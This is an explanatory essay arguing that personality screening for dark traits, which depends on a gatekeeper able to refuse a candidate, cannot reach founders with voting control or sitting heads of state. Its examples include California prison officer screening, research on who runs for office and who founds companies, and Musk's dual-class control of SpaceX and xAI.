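# Why personality screening does not reach founders, controlling owners and heads of state

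## What personality screening is and what gives it force

Personality screening means assessing a person's traits or record before giving them power or renewing it, while keeping the option to refuse. Police forces screen recruits, and the US military screens the people who handle nuclear weapons. Governments do something similar when they investigate applicants for security clearances. The usual tools are questionnaires, interviews and background checks.

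Since 2020 a few researchers have argued for extending personality screening to heads of government and chief executives, partly because of what such people might do with very powerful AI. But many of the people likely to command such AI founded the company they run, control its votes, or won an election, without going through anything like a police recruit's assessment. Whether screening could work on them depends on what makes it work on anyone, which is easiest to see in a routine hire.

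### A prison officer in California

California counts its prison officers as peace officers, the same legal category as its highway police, and state law requires every candidate to be free of mental or emotional conditions that might affect how they use their powers. Applicants go through a background investigation and then a psychological evaluation. According to CDCR's *Psychological Exam*, the state prison department's guide for applicants, the evaluation consists of two written personality inventories, a questionnaire about psychological history and an interview with a psychologist. Applicants who miss the written test and don't rebook may lose their place in the process and have to wait 30 days before applying again.

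By this stage the applicant already holds a job offer. The *Peace Officer Psychological Screening Manual* (Spilberg and Corey, 2014), the state's official guide for screening psychologists, explains that an evaluation that looks for mental conditions counts as a medical examination under disability law. The employer therefore has to make a conditional offer first, and can withdraw it based on the results.

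The state's human resources department, CalHR, makes the psychological decision for the prison department. It screens about 6,000 candidates a year for 33 departments, according to its *Psychological Screening Program* (2017). One psychologist interviews the candidate and writes a recommendation, and CalHR's staff psychologists then clear or disqualify the candidate. Second interviews are very common. If they disqualify the candidate, CalHR notifies both the hiring department and the candidate, who may appeal in writing to a separate body, the State Personnel Board.

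Spilberg and Corey describe the aim as screening out, meaning that the psychologist tries to reject applicants who pose a risk, not to identify those who would make the best officers. Since 2009 the state's rules have covered ordinary personality traits as well as mental disorders, on the reasoning that a personality disorder is an extreme and inflexible form of a trait that everyone has to some degree. The psychologist has to weigh test scores against the interview, the records and the background investigators' findings. Spilberg and Corey acknowledge that the process rejects some suitable people and clears some unsuitable ones.

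At least 40 US states nonetheless require such evaluations for police, and psychologists carry out an estimated 100,000 of them a year. Spilberg and Corey give the power that comes with the job as the reason. An officer can detain, search and use force on people, and so has opportunities for false arrest, planted evidence and extortion that most employees never get. The same reasoning applies, if anything more strongly, to people with more power, which is why extending screening to them looks so natural.

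### The dark traits

California's psychologists look at a broad range of qualities, including impulse control, tolerance of stress and freedom from bias. The researchers who want to screen leaders focus more narrowly on four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Althaus and Baumann (2020), whose essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* started most of this discussion, describe psychopathy as a mix of callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with little empathy or guilt. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration. Machiavellianism is manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality, and sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering. People high in one of these traits tend to be high in the others.

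All four traits are matters of degree. Plenty of people flatter their boss or enjoy a rival's small misfortune, but very few would enjoy watching torture. Any screening scheme has to set a cutoff for a "high" score, which is partly a convention, and the share of people above it can vary widely with the instrument. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on the same subject, cites a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) that put the prevalence of psychopathy among adults at about 4.5 percent across all instruments, but at 1.2 percent on the best-known clinical checklist, which critics fault for relying heavily on criminal behaviour. The essay also warns against demonising people who score high, and holds that one can feel compassion for a person and still keep them out of a position of power.

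Althaus and Baumann are concerned with transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the course of society. Psychopathy goes with extreme risk-taking, so they expect a leader high in dark traits to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions while building such a system. They also expect such leaders to be more willing to make threats, which makes conflicts more likely to escalate. Their worst case is permanent rule, for example by a Stalin who commanded advanced AI and had technology that kept him from dying. *What is malevolence?* adds that even if the people in control of transformative AI were only as malevolent as the general population, there would still be a real chance of getting a malevolent one.

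Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence for screening leaders is thin. They call the AI scenarios speculative and the evidence tying malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as great-power war, "fairly weak". The case for screening rests far more on how large the harm could be than on any measured effect.

### Four conditions

If a psychologist gave the same two inventories and the same interview to someone who already ran a country or owned a company outright, the instruments would be just as good. But the subject could decline, or take the test and ignore the result, without consequence. Most of the force of the Californian procedure comes from the applicant's situation, and four features of that situation matter.

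*The candidate must ask someone for the post.* California's regulations define a peace officer candidate as anyone who applies, whatever their rank or experience. Because applicants want the job, the state never has to compel them to cooperate. An applicant who skips the test or withholds treatment records only stalls their own application.

*The gatekeeper does not depend on the candidate.* A gatekeeper is the person or body able to refuse someone a position or remove them from it. CalHR's psychologists will never work for the recruits they assess and owe them nothing. They do face some pressure, but it comes from the hiring departments rather than the recruits, because CalHR renews its contracts with those departments every year and a department short of staff might well prefer a lenient screener.

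*Candidates can fail a defined standard.* The psychologists apply a legal requirement and ten screening dimensions. Without such a standard, they could describe a candidate accurately and in detail, but nobody could tell whether the description was grounds for refusal, and the candidate would have nothing definite to appeal against.

*A refusal or removal is binding.* Disqualified candidates can appeal, but they can't overrule the decision or choose the board that hears the appeal. They can't bypass the process either, because the state requires certification before anyone takes up a peace officer post.

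A position can meet some of these conditions and not others. The table below applies them to four positions. The missile officer is covered by the Personnel Reliability Program, the US military's continuing check on people who handle nuclear weapons. Under this program, the Department of the Air Force does not let anyone who fails its reliability standard stay in a nuclear position.

| Position | Must ask someone for the post? | Gatekeeper independent of the candidate? | Standard to fail? | Does a refusal or removal hold? |
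|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile officer | Yes, a certifying official, usually the commander | Yes | Yes, a written reliability standard | Yes |
| Hired chief executive | Yes, the board | Mostly, at the time of hiring | Only if the board sets one | Yes |
| Founder with voting control | No | No, the founder elects the directors | No | Only if the founder votes for it |
| Elected US president | Yes, the voters | Yes at the election, less so in office | No personality standard | Yes at the election; removal in mid-term is hard |

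Personality screening could reach hired chief executives fairly easily. A board that wanted to use an assessment could make it part of the search, and the only thing missing is an agreed standard.

A founder with voting control meets none of these conditions, although one who needs money must still ask investors for it. Elon Musk's position at SpaceX is an example, though it implies nothing about his personality. SpaceX is a rocket company that acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Under the share structure in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk can elect and remove most of the directors, and Fortune (2026) reported that only votes he controls could dismiss him as chief executive.

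The president is a mixed case. A presidential candidate asks millions of voters for the job, and they can refuse. But they have no common standard of character and no way to make the candidate meet with a psychologist. After the inauguration, the president also directs many of the officials who might otherwise do the checking.

### The proposal to test leaders

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, ones that a clever person can't easily game. They name heads of government and chief executives as people to test. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that society could make non-malevolence a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful new technologies.

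The emphasis on manipulation comes from a worry that current methods miss some dangerous people. Psychologists mostly measure dark traits by asking people about themselves, and people can lie. Clinicians mostly diagnose those who have committed crimes or whose lives have fallen apart. A callous, grandiose person with good impulse control has no reason to see a therapist and may never be convicted of a crime. Althaus and Baumann think such a person is probably more dangerous than an impulsive one, and existing checklists, which give points for impulsiveness, are poorly suited to finding them.

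No manipulation-proof measure existed when *What is malevolence?* came out, and the paper is not especially optimistic about developing one. It suggests asking a candidate's former colleagues and associates, who are harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, but a charming candidate may have fooled them too, or may bribe them. Some psychologists have tried performance tests that hide which trait they measure, but the few that exist seem to measure it badly. Brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity might be the hardest to fake, but they would need a good deal of scientific progress. Researchers would also have to calibrate them on diagnosed psychopaths, the unrepresentative group that the new measure is supposed to get beyond.

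A working test would also create problems. Althaus and Baumann point out that a government could use it to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Some people would consider it unfair to judge anyone by traits they cannot change rather than by what they have done. Unless the test were perfect, it would also flag some harmless people and miss some dangerous ones.

Althaus and Baumann offer several explanations for the lack of interest in screening so far. The research is difficult and expensive. A company or party may benefit from a ruthless leader who negotiates well and wins over the public. Most people probably overrate their own ability to spot a malevolent person, so they see little need for a test, and most elected or appointed government posts don't require one. Althaus and Baumann doubt that even a perfectly accurate measure would become widespread. But they note that people accept intrusive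 checks when the stakes are high, even though they wouldn't for a routine job. For a top-secret clearance, for example, investigators interview former spouses and neighbours and go through psychiatric records. Althaus and Baumann add that adoption by even a few companies or government departments would be a worthwhile start.

The clearance comparison is a good one, but a clearance requires someone who can grant or withhold it. Althaus and Baumann write mostly about whether anyone could build the test and whether anyone would want it, and much less about who could make a sitting head of government take it.

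Althaus and Baumann offer a partial answer, which is that a test might work through publicity. Many people suspected early on that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but the suspicion never became common knowledge. Accusations were dangerous to make, and others could dismiss them as slander. A trusted public result might have changed that and reduced these men's support before they consolidated power. People who seek high office also have a reason to volunteer for a credible test, since it would let them prove they can be trusted. This is probably the best argument for developing such measures even where no gatekeeper exists. But it assumes strong norms in favour of testing leaders and wide trust in the results, neither of which exists now. Althaus and Baumann also raise the "frightening possibility" that some voters want a leader who is at least moderately malevolent. The argument also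 fits candidates for election better than founders with voting control, who can keep their position without being liked.

The proposal may therefore have a structural gap. Screening gets its force from someone's ability to refuse a candidate, and often no one has that ability near the top, where the people who could do the most damage with powerful AI are likely to be. If so, even a perfect test would change less than its supporters hope, because it would not give anyone the power to refuse. This claim could be wrong in several ways. Some boards or trustees may be able to dismiss a founder. Legislators may be able to create a power to refuse where none existed, as they have in some regulated industries, and publicity may have more effect than the table indicates. Much of the danger may also come from people further down, whom an employer can already refuse.

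## Who puts themselves forward to found companies and run for office

Founders aren't hired by anyone. Almost anyone can register a company, and the people who end up running large ones mostly wanted to start something and kept at it when it went badly. Most adult citizens can likewise decide to run for office, although parties may then choose among those who do. Founders and candidates both volunteer, which social scientists call self-selection. If people high in dark traits volunteer more often than others, they will be overrepresented in both groups before anyone has judged them.

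### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how quickly this could add up. The multipliers in it are invented and don't come from any study.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 adults are high on some dark trait. That 1 percent is roughly the prevalence of psychopathy under the strictest clinical checklist. If 1 in 100 of the other 99,000 adults try to found a company, and people high on the trait are five times as likely to try, there are 990 ordinary entrants and 50 high scorers. High scorers therefore make up 4.8 percent of entrants. If 1 in 10 ordinary entrants succeed, and high scorers are twice as likely to, the successful founders are 99 ordinary people and 10 high scorers. High scorers are then 9.2 percent of successful founders, up from 1 percent of all the adults.

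More than nine in ten winners are still below the cutoff. But if ten of these winners each ran a company building very powerful AI, the chance that at least one was a high scorer would be about 62 percent, compared with about 10 percent for ten people picked at random from the population. A screen that turned away half of the high-scoring entrants and nobody else would bring high scorers' share of the winners back down to 4.8 percent.

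The argument therefore depends on how much more often such people enter, and how much more often they win once they do. There is some evidence on entry, mostly from politics, and much less on winning.

### Political ambition

Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11,610 people online in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland for *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, the most useful study of entry into politics. They measured a trait called honesty-humility, which combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Its low end overlaps heavily with what the dark traits have in common. After adjusting for factors such as age, gender, education and interest in politics, they estimated that someone with the lowest possible score had a 21 percent chance of ever having run for office, compared with 2 percent for someone with the highest.

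That tenfold gap compares the two extremes of the scale, and most people are much closer together. People at the 75th percentile of honesty-humility were only 3 percentage points less likely to have run than people at the 25th. Still, the pattern held in all five countries, and it was the only one of six broad personality traits with a consistent link to both ambition and recruitment. People at the bottom of the scale were also more likely to feel qualified for office (65 percent against 29) and to have had someone ask them to run (14 percent against 6). So recruiters do not seem to correct for self-selection. Van de Wardt and colleagues can't tell whether recruiters prefer such people, fail to notice the trait, or meet them more often because they promote themselves.

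The study has some weaknesses. It measured each trait with just four questions. It also didn't ask which office people had run for, and most of the candidacies were probably local. About 1 in 15 respondents (773) said they had run for something, which seems high even counting village councils, and people low in honesty are presumably more likely to invent a candidacy. The researchers think anonymity encouraged truthful answers, but it also let people lie without consequences.

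Most other studies measure the wish to run, which is further from holding power. Blais, Pruysers and Chen (2019), in *Why Do They Run?*, found that honesty-humility, extraversion and narcissism best predicted political ambition. Much of the early work used students. Peterson and Palmer (2019), in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, found that people high in Machiavellianism had more ambition and expected to enjoy campaigning. Narcissists often thought about running and felt qualified, but according to a summary by Susquehanna University, where Peterson teaches, they were less interested in the work of a campaign. Because running takes persistence, some people who like the idea of office will drop out when they learn what it involves.

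The biggest effect comes from a study that probably deserves the least weight. *The Dark is Rising* (Peterson and Palmer, 2021) surveyed 804 Americans who were paid to take part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents at the top of a combined dark-trait scale were about 60 percentage points more likely than those at the bottom to have thought about running for office "many times". But the three dark traits correlated with one another at between 0.81 and 0.89, so the survey barely distinguished between them. People high in Machiavellianism also reported doing more charitable work. One explanation is that some respondents agreed with whatever the survey asked, which would produce a correlation between almost any two answers.

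At least one American study, *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* (Sendinc and Hatemi, 2023), looked at people who had actually run for office. In its large, nationally representative sample, narcissists were more likely both to be interested in office and to run for it. The study measured narcissism by asking people whether they were narcissists. Narcissists are often quite willing to say yes, but the question would be much less useful for identifying someone who wanted to hide the trait.

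The main contrary result comes from Denmark, where Schumacher and Zettler (2019), in *House of Cards or West Wing?*, surveyed 239 candidates for the national parliament. The candidates reported more honesty-humility than ordinary citizens did, and the more experienced politicians reported higher levels still. Van de Wardt and colleagues offer two explanations. Politicians may flatter themselves when surveyed as politicians, or candidates low in the trait may enter local politics in large numbers but fail to reach higher office. The second would be good news, since it would mean that some stage between the village council and parliament already screens out such candidates. Nobody has tested this by following the same candidates from local to national politics.

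The best evidence here on the second multiplier, the advantage in winning, comes from Germany. For *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?*, Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022) gave a six-item questionnaire to candidates after six state elections and got 1,632 usable responses. The candidates averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, which was 0.5 to 0.7 points above a sample of German students who had taken similar but longer tests. That comparison is rough, partly because one of the six items is "I want my rivals to fail", which almost any election candidate would agree with. The comparison between winners and losers is cleaner because both groups answered the same questions. Winners scored slightly lower, and the difference disappeared once Maier and colleagues controlled for broader personality traits, so the multiplier for winning a German state seat looks like one rather than the two in the example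 above.

### The wish to start a company

The evidence on founders is thinner, and findings differ on which traits matter. *Your Dark Side Can Motivate You to Start a Business* (McLarty, Skorodziyevskiy and Muldoon, 2025) describes a study of 345 American employees who took a personality survey and, two weeks later, reported whether they meant to start a business. Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted the intention, even after the researchers accounted for ordinary personality traits and attitudes to entrepreneurship, but narcissism did not.

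The result in Spain was almost the reverse. López-Núñez, Esteban-Gonzalo and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in entrepreneurial tendencies*, studied 591 adults and found that narcissism was one of the stronger predictors of an entrepreneurial disposition. Dolan (2026), in *These two dark personality traits are significant predictors of entrepreneurial spirit*, reports that psychopathy had a smaller effect and that Machiavellianism dropped out of the final model. The full model explained 41 percent of the variation, but the dark traits account for only part of that, because the model also includes age, gender, openness to experience and whether the person was already self-employed.

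The two studies also measured different things. The Americans said whether they planned to start a business, while the Spaniards rated how often they spot opportunities and come up with ideas. Narcissists will tend to rate themselves highly on the second kind of question whether or not the rating is accurate. *Narcissism and psychopathy linked to entrepreneurial mindsets* (Petrova, 2026) raises the same problem. Neither study tracked whether participants went on to found a company, let alone a large one. McLarty and his co-authors acknowledge that people with these traits may never act on the wish to start a business, or may lack what it takes to run one.

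There is a little evidence on how those who put themselves forward fare. Brownell, in *Do Nice Entrepreneurs Finish Last?*, reports that psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism all draw people towards entrepreneurship, but that only narcissism is associated with better performance of the new venture. Even that benefit is uncertain, because a review by Liu and colleagues (2021), *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship*, concludes that narcissism makes people keener to start a business but then hinders them in spotting opportunities and learning from failure. *What is malevolence?* suggests that psychopathy can also hold people back, since impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals make it harder to gain power or keep it.

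It seems fairly likely, then, that people high in dark traits are more willing than average to run for office and probably to found companies. Putting the difference at fivefold would be a guess, and there is little evidence that they are generally more likely to win. The founders who matter most for AI are a tiny and very unusual group, so surveys of employees or students may reveal little about them.

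### Leaders who were never filtered

All of this concerns averages, but the political scientist Gautam Mukunda's leader filtration theory, which he presented in his book *Indispensable* (2012), is about how much leaders vary.

Most organisations watch their future leaders for years. At each promotion, colleagues and superiors can turn down people who seem odd, reckless or hard to work with, so the remaining candidates for the top job look much alike. Mukunda calls such leaders filtered. Whoever gets the job, the runner-up would have done much the same. Unfiltered leaders reach the top before the people who would normally evaluate them have done so properly, perhaps because of a famous name or a sudden crisis. Some turn out brilliant and others disastrous. Filtering would have removed both kinds, since both seem odd and can be hard to tell apart before they reach the top.

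Mukunda tested this mainly on American presidents. He sorted them into filtered and unfiltered groups by how long they had spent in senior office before the presidency, then compared the groups using historians' rankings. The filtered presidents clustered in the middle, while the unfiltered ones were more common at the top and the bottom. Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress, is his main example of an unfiltered success. Mukunda also studied leaders in other settings and compared Neville Chamberlain, a thoroughly filtered British prime minister, with Winston Churchill.

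There are good reasons to doubt this pattern. A few dozen presidents are a small sample, and moving two or three of them between groups could change the result. Historians' rankings tend to favour dramatic presidencies, so a competent president may land in the middle because little happened during the term. Crises alone could also produce the whole pattern, if voters turn to outsiders in bad times and presidents earn extreme reputations in those same periods. Deciding which leaders count as unfiltered also takes judgement. Churchill had been in Parliament for almost four decades by 1940, but Mukunda counts him as unfiltered because the system had examined and rejected him, and only the war brought him back. That reading is reasonable, but a theory that leaves this much room for interpretation is hard to prove wrong.

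The theory's basic mechanism still fits founders well, probably better than it fits presidents. A founder starts at the top of a one-person organisation, which then grows underneath them. No superior promoted them and no committee compared them with internal rivals, whereas a hired chief executive of the same company would usually have spent twenty years being compared with other people. If Mukunda is right, founders should vary more than hired executives, including in dark traits.

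This doesn't imply that founders are worse on average, but a test that rejects unusual people will probably reject some who would have done unusually well. For most companies, screening may not be worth that loss. If the founder of a food delivery business turns out badly, investors lose money and some employees have a miserable few years, while a brilliant founder may create something millions of people use. The case for screening is stronger if one bad leader could do permanent damage of the kind Althaus and Baumann worry about, since no number of brilliant founders elsewhere would make up for it.

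### Investors as a substitute for an employer

Founders who need outside money do have to persuade an investor. For technology companies this is usually a venture capital firm, which raises a fund from pension schemes, universities and other large investors, and buys stakes in young companies. Venture capitalists are the closest thing a founder has to a hiring committee. In *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020), the economists Paul Gompers, Will Gornall, Steven Kaplan and Ilya Strebulaev surveyed 885 of them. Nearly all called the management team an important factor in choosing investments, and 47 percent called it the most important one. The average firm spent 118 hours investigating a deal and called ten references.

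Ten reference calls could turn up a history of cruelty or lying. But when Gompers and his colleagues asked what mattered in a team, investors mostly named qualities such as ability, industry experience and passion. These are reasonable things to want in someone who has to build a company, but a callous and gifted founder could have all of them.

The way investors earn their money gives them little reason to screen founders' personalities. A fund's managers typically keep about a fifth of its profits. The fund can lose no more than it put into a company, while a big success can return many times the stake, and a handful of these usually produce most of a fund's gains. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. If ten cautious founders each turn that into $15 million, the fund gets back $150 million. If ten reckless founders produce nine total losses and one stake worth $300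 million, it gets back twice as much. An investor might therefore accept a trait that would alarm a prison psychologist. Investors do care a great deal about whether founders might defraud them, but harm to anyone else enters their calculation only if it is likely to lead to a lawsuit, a fine or a scandal.

Some dark traits may help a founder raise money. In *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"*, an opinion piece for the business school IMD, Michael Watkins (2023) argues that a narcissist's confidence can attract investors and that a chief executive's appetite for risk can help sell an unproven technology. He thinks these traits are tolerable in an ordinary technology firm but dangerous in one that builds AI.

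A disqualification under the Californian procedure is binding, but a founder whom one investor refuses can go to the next, and this difference may matter more than the incentives. If each investor had an 80 percent chance of spotting something wrong and declining, the chance that twenty investors deciding independently would all decline is about 1 percent. Real investors talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but a founder still needs to convince only the most lenient one or few.

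### When investors replace founders

Investors can also replace a founder as chief executive after they have invested, and they used to do so often. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, followed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. Fewer than a quarter were still in charge when their company went public. Four out of five of those who stepped down were pressured to do so.

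Founders look far easier to remove on these figures than the discussion so far suggests. But investors mostly removed founders whose companies had outgrown them. In earlier work, Wasserman found that founders became more likely to lose the job after finishing the first product or raising a new round of money, both signs of success. The company then needed someone who could manage a sales force, and the new investors had the board seats to insist on it. A founder with a troubling personality and a talent for sales could easily meet that requirement.

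Wasserman also described a choice between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who give up control can attract more money and better managers, so they tend to end up with a more valuable company. In a 2017 study of 6,130 American start-ups, he found that each additional degree of founder control, over the board or the chief executive's job, went with a valuation 17 to 22 percent lower. Founders who keep control often give up a good deal of money to do so. Some do it because they believe in what they are building. But founders are still selecting themselves a second time, and those who care most about control are the most likely to stay in charge.

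*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, concludes that replacing founders improved start-ups' performance. To separate the effect of replacement from the troubles that tend to prompt it, Ewens and Marx used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which affect how easily a start-up can hire outside executives. Yet the law professors Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023) that venture capitalists increasingly promise founders job security and freedom from oversight. They reason that founders would naturally prefer to play safe, because most of their wealth and reputation is tied up in one company. Investors who want founders to take risks therefore have to make them comfortable doing so, for example by agreeing not to fire them if a risk goes wrong.

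If Broughman and Wansley are right, investors have been giving up the power to dismiss a founder, the one power that made them resemble an employer, to the founders they most want to back. A founder whose company is growing fast can choose among investors and ask for better terms, including voting rights that will last after the company no longer needs the investors' money.

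## How share classes let an owner choose the people who judge him

The voting rights that a sought-after founder can get from investors matter because shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year. The directors appoint the chief executive, set the pay, judge the work and decide whether the person stays. If no shareholder has more than a few percent of the votes, a chief executive who loses the directors' confidence will normally lose the job.

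A controlling owner has enough votes to decide who sits on the board. If that owner is also the chief executive, the directors have to judge someone who can replace them. This is roughly like letting a recruit in California appoint the state's psychologists and dismiss them after an unwelcome report.

Such directors can't refuse the owner the job, but they still have some influence. They owe legal duties to the company as a whole, see information that outsiders don't, and can resign in public. An owner who respects them may take their advice.

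### The exemption for controlled companies

US stock exchanges try to stop chief executives from filling the board with friends. Nasdaq normally requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent, which broadly means they don't work for the company and have no other tie to it that would cloud their judgement. A nominating committee of independent directors has to choose or recommend board candidates, and a similar committee deals with executives' pay.

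A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, can ignore all of these requirements. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, lists the exemptions and says the company intends to use some of them.

The exemption probably matters less than it seems to, because even if Nasdaq abolished it, the owner of a controlled company would still choose the board. An independent nominating committee would recommend candidates, but the owner could turn them all down. The committee might still do some good, because the owner would have to reject a well-qualified outsider openly. The board also decides which of its own directors count as independent, and a director can qualify despite owing the seat entirely to the owner's votes.

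### How few shares a majority takes

If every share has one vote, a founder needs more than half the shares to guarantee a majority. Dual-class shares let him keep that majority with a much smaller stake. The company sells shares with one vote each to the public, while the founder keeps shares that carry more votes, usually ten.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company's shares, with *k* votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. If there are *N* shares, the founder has *keN* votes and the others have (1 − *e*)*N*. The *N* cancels out, and the founder's share of the votes is

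*v* = *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

If a founder owns a fraction *e* of the company in shares with *k* votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder has a majority when *ke* is greater than 1 − *e*, which means *e* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). The founder therefore needs about 9.1 percent of the company with ten votes a share, and about 4.8 percent with twenty.

| Share of the company owned | Votes at one per share | Votes at ten per share |
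|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 30% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% |

A founder who starts with half the company can therefore sell four fifths of that stake and still outvote everyone else combined.

Real figures differ from the formula because founders rarely hold all of the ten-vote shares and nothing else. Early investors and colleagues often have some too, and founders often own some ordinary shares. Both facts reduce the founder's share of the votes. A more general version replaces *k* with *a*, the average number of votes on the founder's shares, and gives everyone else's shares an average of *b* votes:

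*v* = *ae* / (*ae* + *b*(1 − *e*))

According to the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus, Elon Musk owned about 46.4 percent of the company's shares after the sale, excluding some options. The simple formula would give him 89.6 percent of the votes. But his shares carry an average of about 8.7 votes each and everyone else's about 1.6, so the general formula gives 82.4 percent, the figure SpaceX reported.

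Shares with no votes have the opposite effect because they lower *b*. A company's charter can also give one class of shares special rights that neither formula includes, and at SpaceX these rights matter more than the ten votes.

### SpaceX

SpaceX published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, on 20 May and listed on 12 June. SpaceX owns xAI, so whoever controls SpaceX also controls a developer of advanced AI. Musk founded SpaceX and is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

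Before SpaceX's listing, Musk had 85.1 percent of the votes. Selling 556 million new shares to the public reduced this to 84.4 percent. Both figures include 350 million ten-vote shares that he has the option to buy, while the 82.4 percent figure excludes them. The options also explain why a Reuters report in August, published by The Standard as *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026), put his stake in the company at 48.4 percent rather than 46.4 percent.

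Musk can already vote 1.3 billion SpaceX shares that he has not yet earned. He keeps one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, the highest being $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on market value and on data centres beyond Earth. Without these shares he would have about 40 percent of the shares and 78 percent of the votes, so his control doesn't currently depend on them.

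Musk holds 91.6 percent of the ten-vote shares, known as Class B. Class B holders vote separately to elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the current eight. All shareholders together elect the other three, and Musk has most of those votes too. He can remove any other director without giving a reason, but only holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove him as director, chairman or chief executive.

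The separate vote makes Musk's control much more secure than the 9.1 percent threshold implies. A Class B share normally turns into an ordinary share when its owner sells it. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them and the company issued no more, Musk would keep a majority of the class as long as he held more than that number, which is about 3.6 percent of all the company's shares. The 1.3 billion shares he hasn't earned would be enough by themselves for as long as he stayed in his job, which is one of the conditions of the award.

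Class B shares also keep their ten votes if he passes them to family members. An heir could therefore choose most of the board without anyone having assessed the heir either.

Suppose SpaceX's directors wanted every senior executive to take a personality assessment. They could make it a condition of employment for the chief financial officer, but they could only ask Musk, who could decline and then replace them for raising it.

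At most dual-class companies, the board can, at least in theory, dismiss the founder. heise online's *SpaceX after IPO*, citing Reuters, points out that two classes of shares are no longer unusual, but that SpaceX's board has lost this power. The power has some value even if an owner can then use their votes to replace the directors, because doing so takes time, and meanwhile everyone knows that the directors thought the situation bad enough to act.

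SpaceX's board counts five of its eight members as independent, which would satisfy Nasdaq's ordinary rule. The committee that recommends new directors would not, because the board doesn't list one of the committee's three members, the investor Antonio Gracias, as independent. Several directors have long known Musk. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chairs that committee, also sits on the board of Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, and Gracias and Steve Jurvetson used to. Luke Nosek, like Musk, co-founded PayPal.

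None of this suggests that the directors have done anything wrong, and people who have known a leader for years may well be the best judges of his character. But at SpaceX they would have to deliver an unfavourable judgement to the person who decides whether they keep their seats.

### The pension funds' letter

A week before the prospectus became public, three public pension officials wrote to SpaceX, relying on press reports about its plans. Mark Levine and Thomas DiNapoli are the comptrollers, or chief financial officers, of New York City and New York State. Marcie Frost runs CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Together, the funds had more than $1 trillion.

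Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, objected above all to the rule on removing Musk, which they said made him "essentially" impossible to fire without his consent. They considered this more restrictive than the arrangements at Meta or Alphabet. They asked SpaceX to drop the rule, and either to give every share one vote or to let the extra votes expire within seven years. They also asked for a majority of independent directors, fully independent committees and a chair other than the chief executive. They wanted deals with Musk's other companies to require approval from independent directors and from a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders.

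Their remaining requests concerned lawsuits. SpaceX planned to send some shareholder claims to arbitration, and to let shareholders sue on the company's behalf only if they held 3 percent of its shares.

An investor who dislikes a company's rules can normally decline to buy its shares. But large pension funds put much of their money into index funds, which automatically hold nearly every big company. Levine and colleagues explained that once SpaceX joined the main indices, these pension funds would own part of it whether or not they approved.

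The June prospectus kept the ten-vote shares, the removal rule, the arbitration clause and the 3 percent threshold. SpaceX told investors that its board considered the leadership structure appropriate, and that Musk's large stake gave him an economic incentive to help the company succeed. It also warned them that they would have little or no influence over the election of directors.

To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, SpaceX shareholders must have held at least 3 percent of the company for at least six months. At the offering price, that stake was worth about $53 billion. They must also canvass the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes. Everyone other than Musk has less than 18 percent between them, so a shareholder who wanted a vote on whether the company should assess its chief executive's character would have to canvass Musk, who is the chief executive.

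The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of US asset owners, sent its own letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), on 9 June. Three days later SpaceX went public, raising $85.7 billion, and its market value soon passed $2 trillion. Buyers may have disliked the terms, but they bought the shares anyway.

Those buyers made a single decision about a 54-year-old founder with a long record. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* quotes governance experts at Harvard Law School who ask whether he will still be the best leader for SpaceX at 84. Personality is fairly stable, but health, judgement and circumstances aren't, which is why the US military keeps checking its missile officers after clearing them. Shareholders can ordinarily do something similar by voting directors out, but Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, told Axios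 that SpaceX's rules essentially eliminate investors' input for as long as the company exists.

A regulator can still get an owner out of a position, whatever the shareholders want. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, alleged that Musk's posts about taking Tesla private were false and misleading. He settled without admitting or denying the allegation, paid a $20 million penalty and gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years. But the regulator needed an alleged breach of a specific law, and Musk remained Tesla's chief executive throughout.

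### Meta and Alphabet

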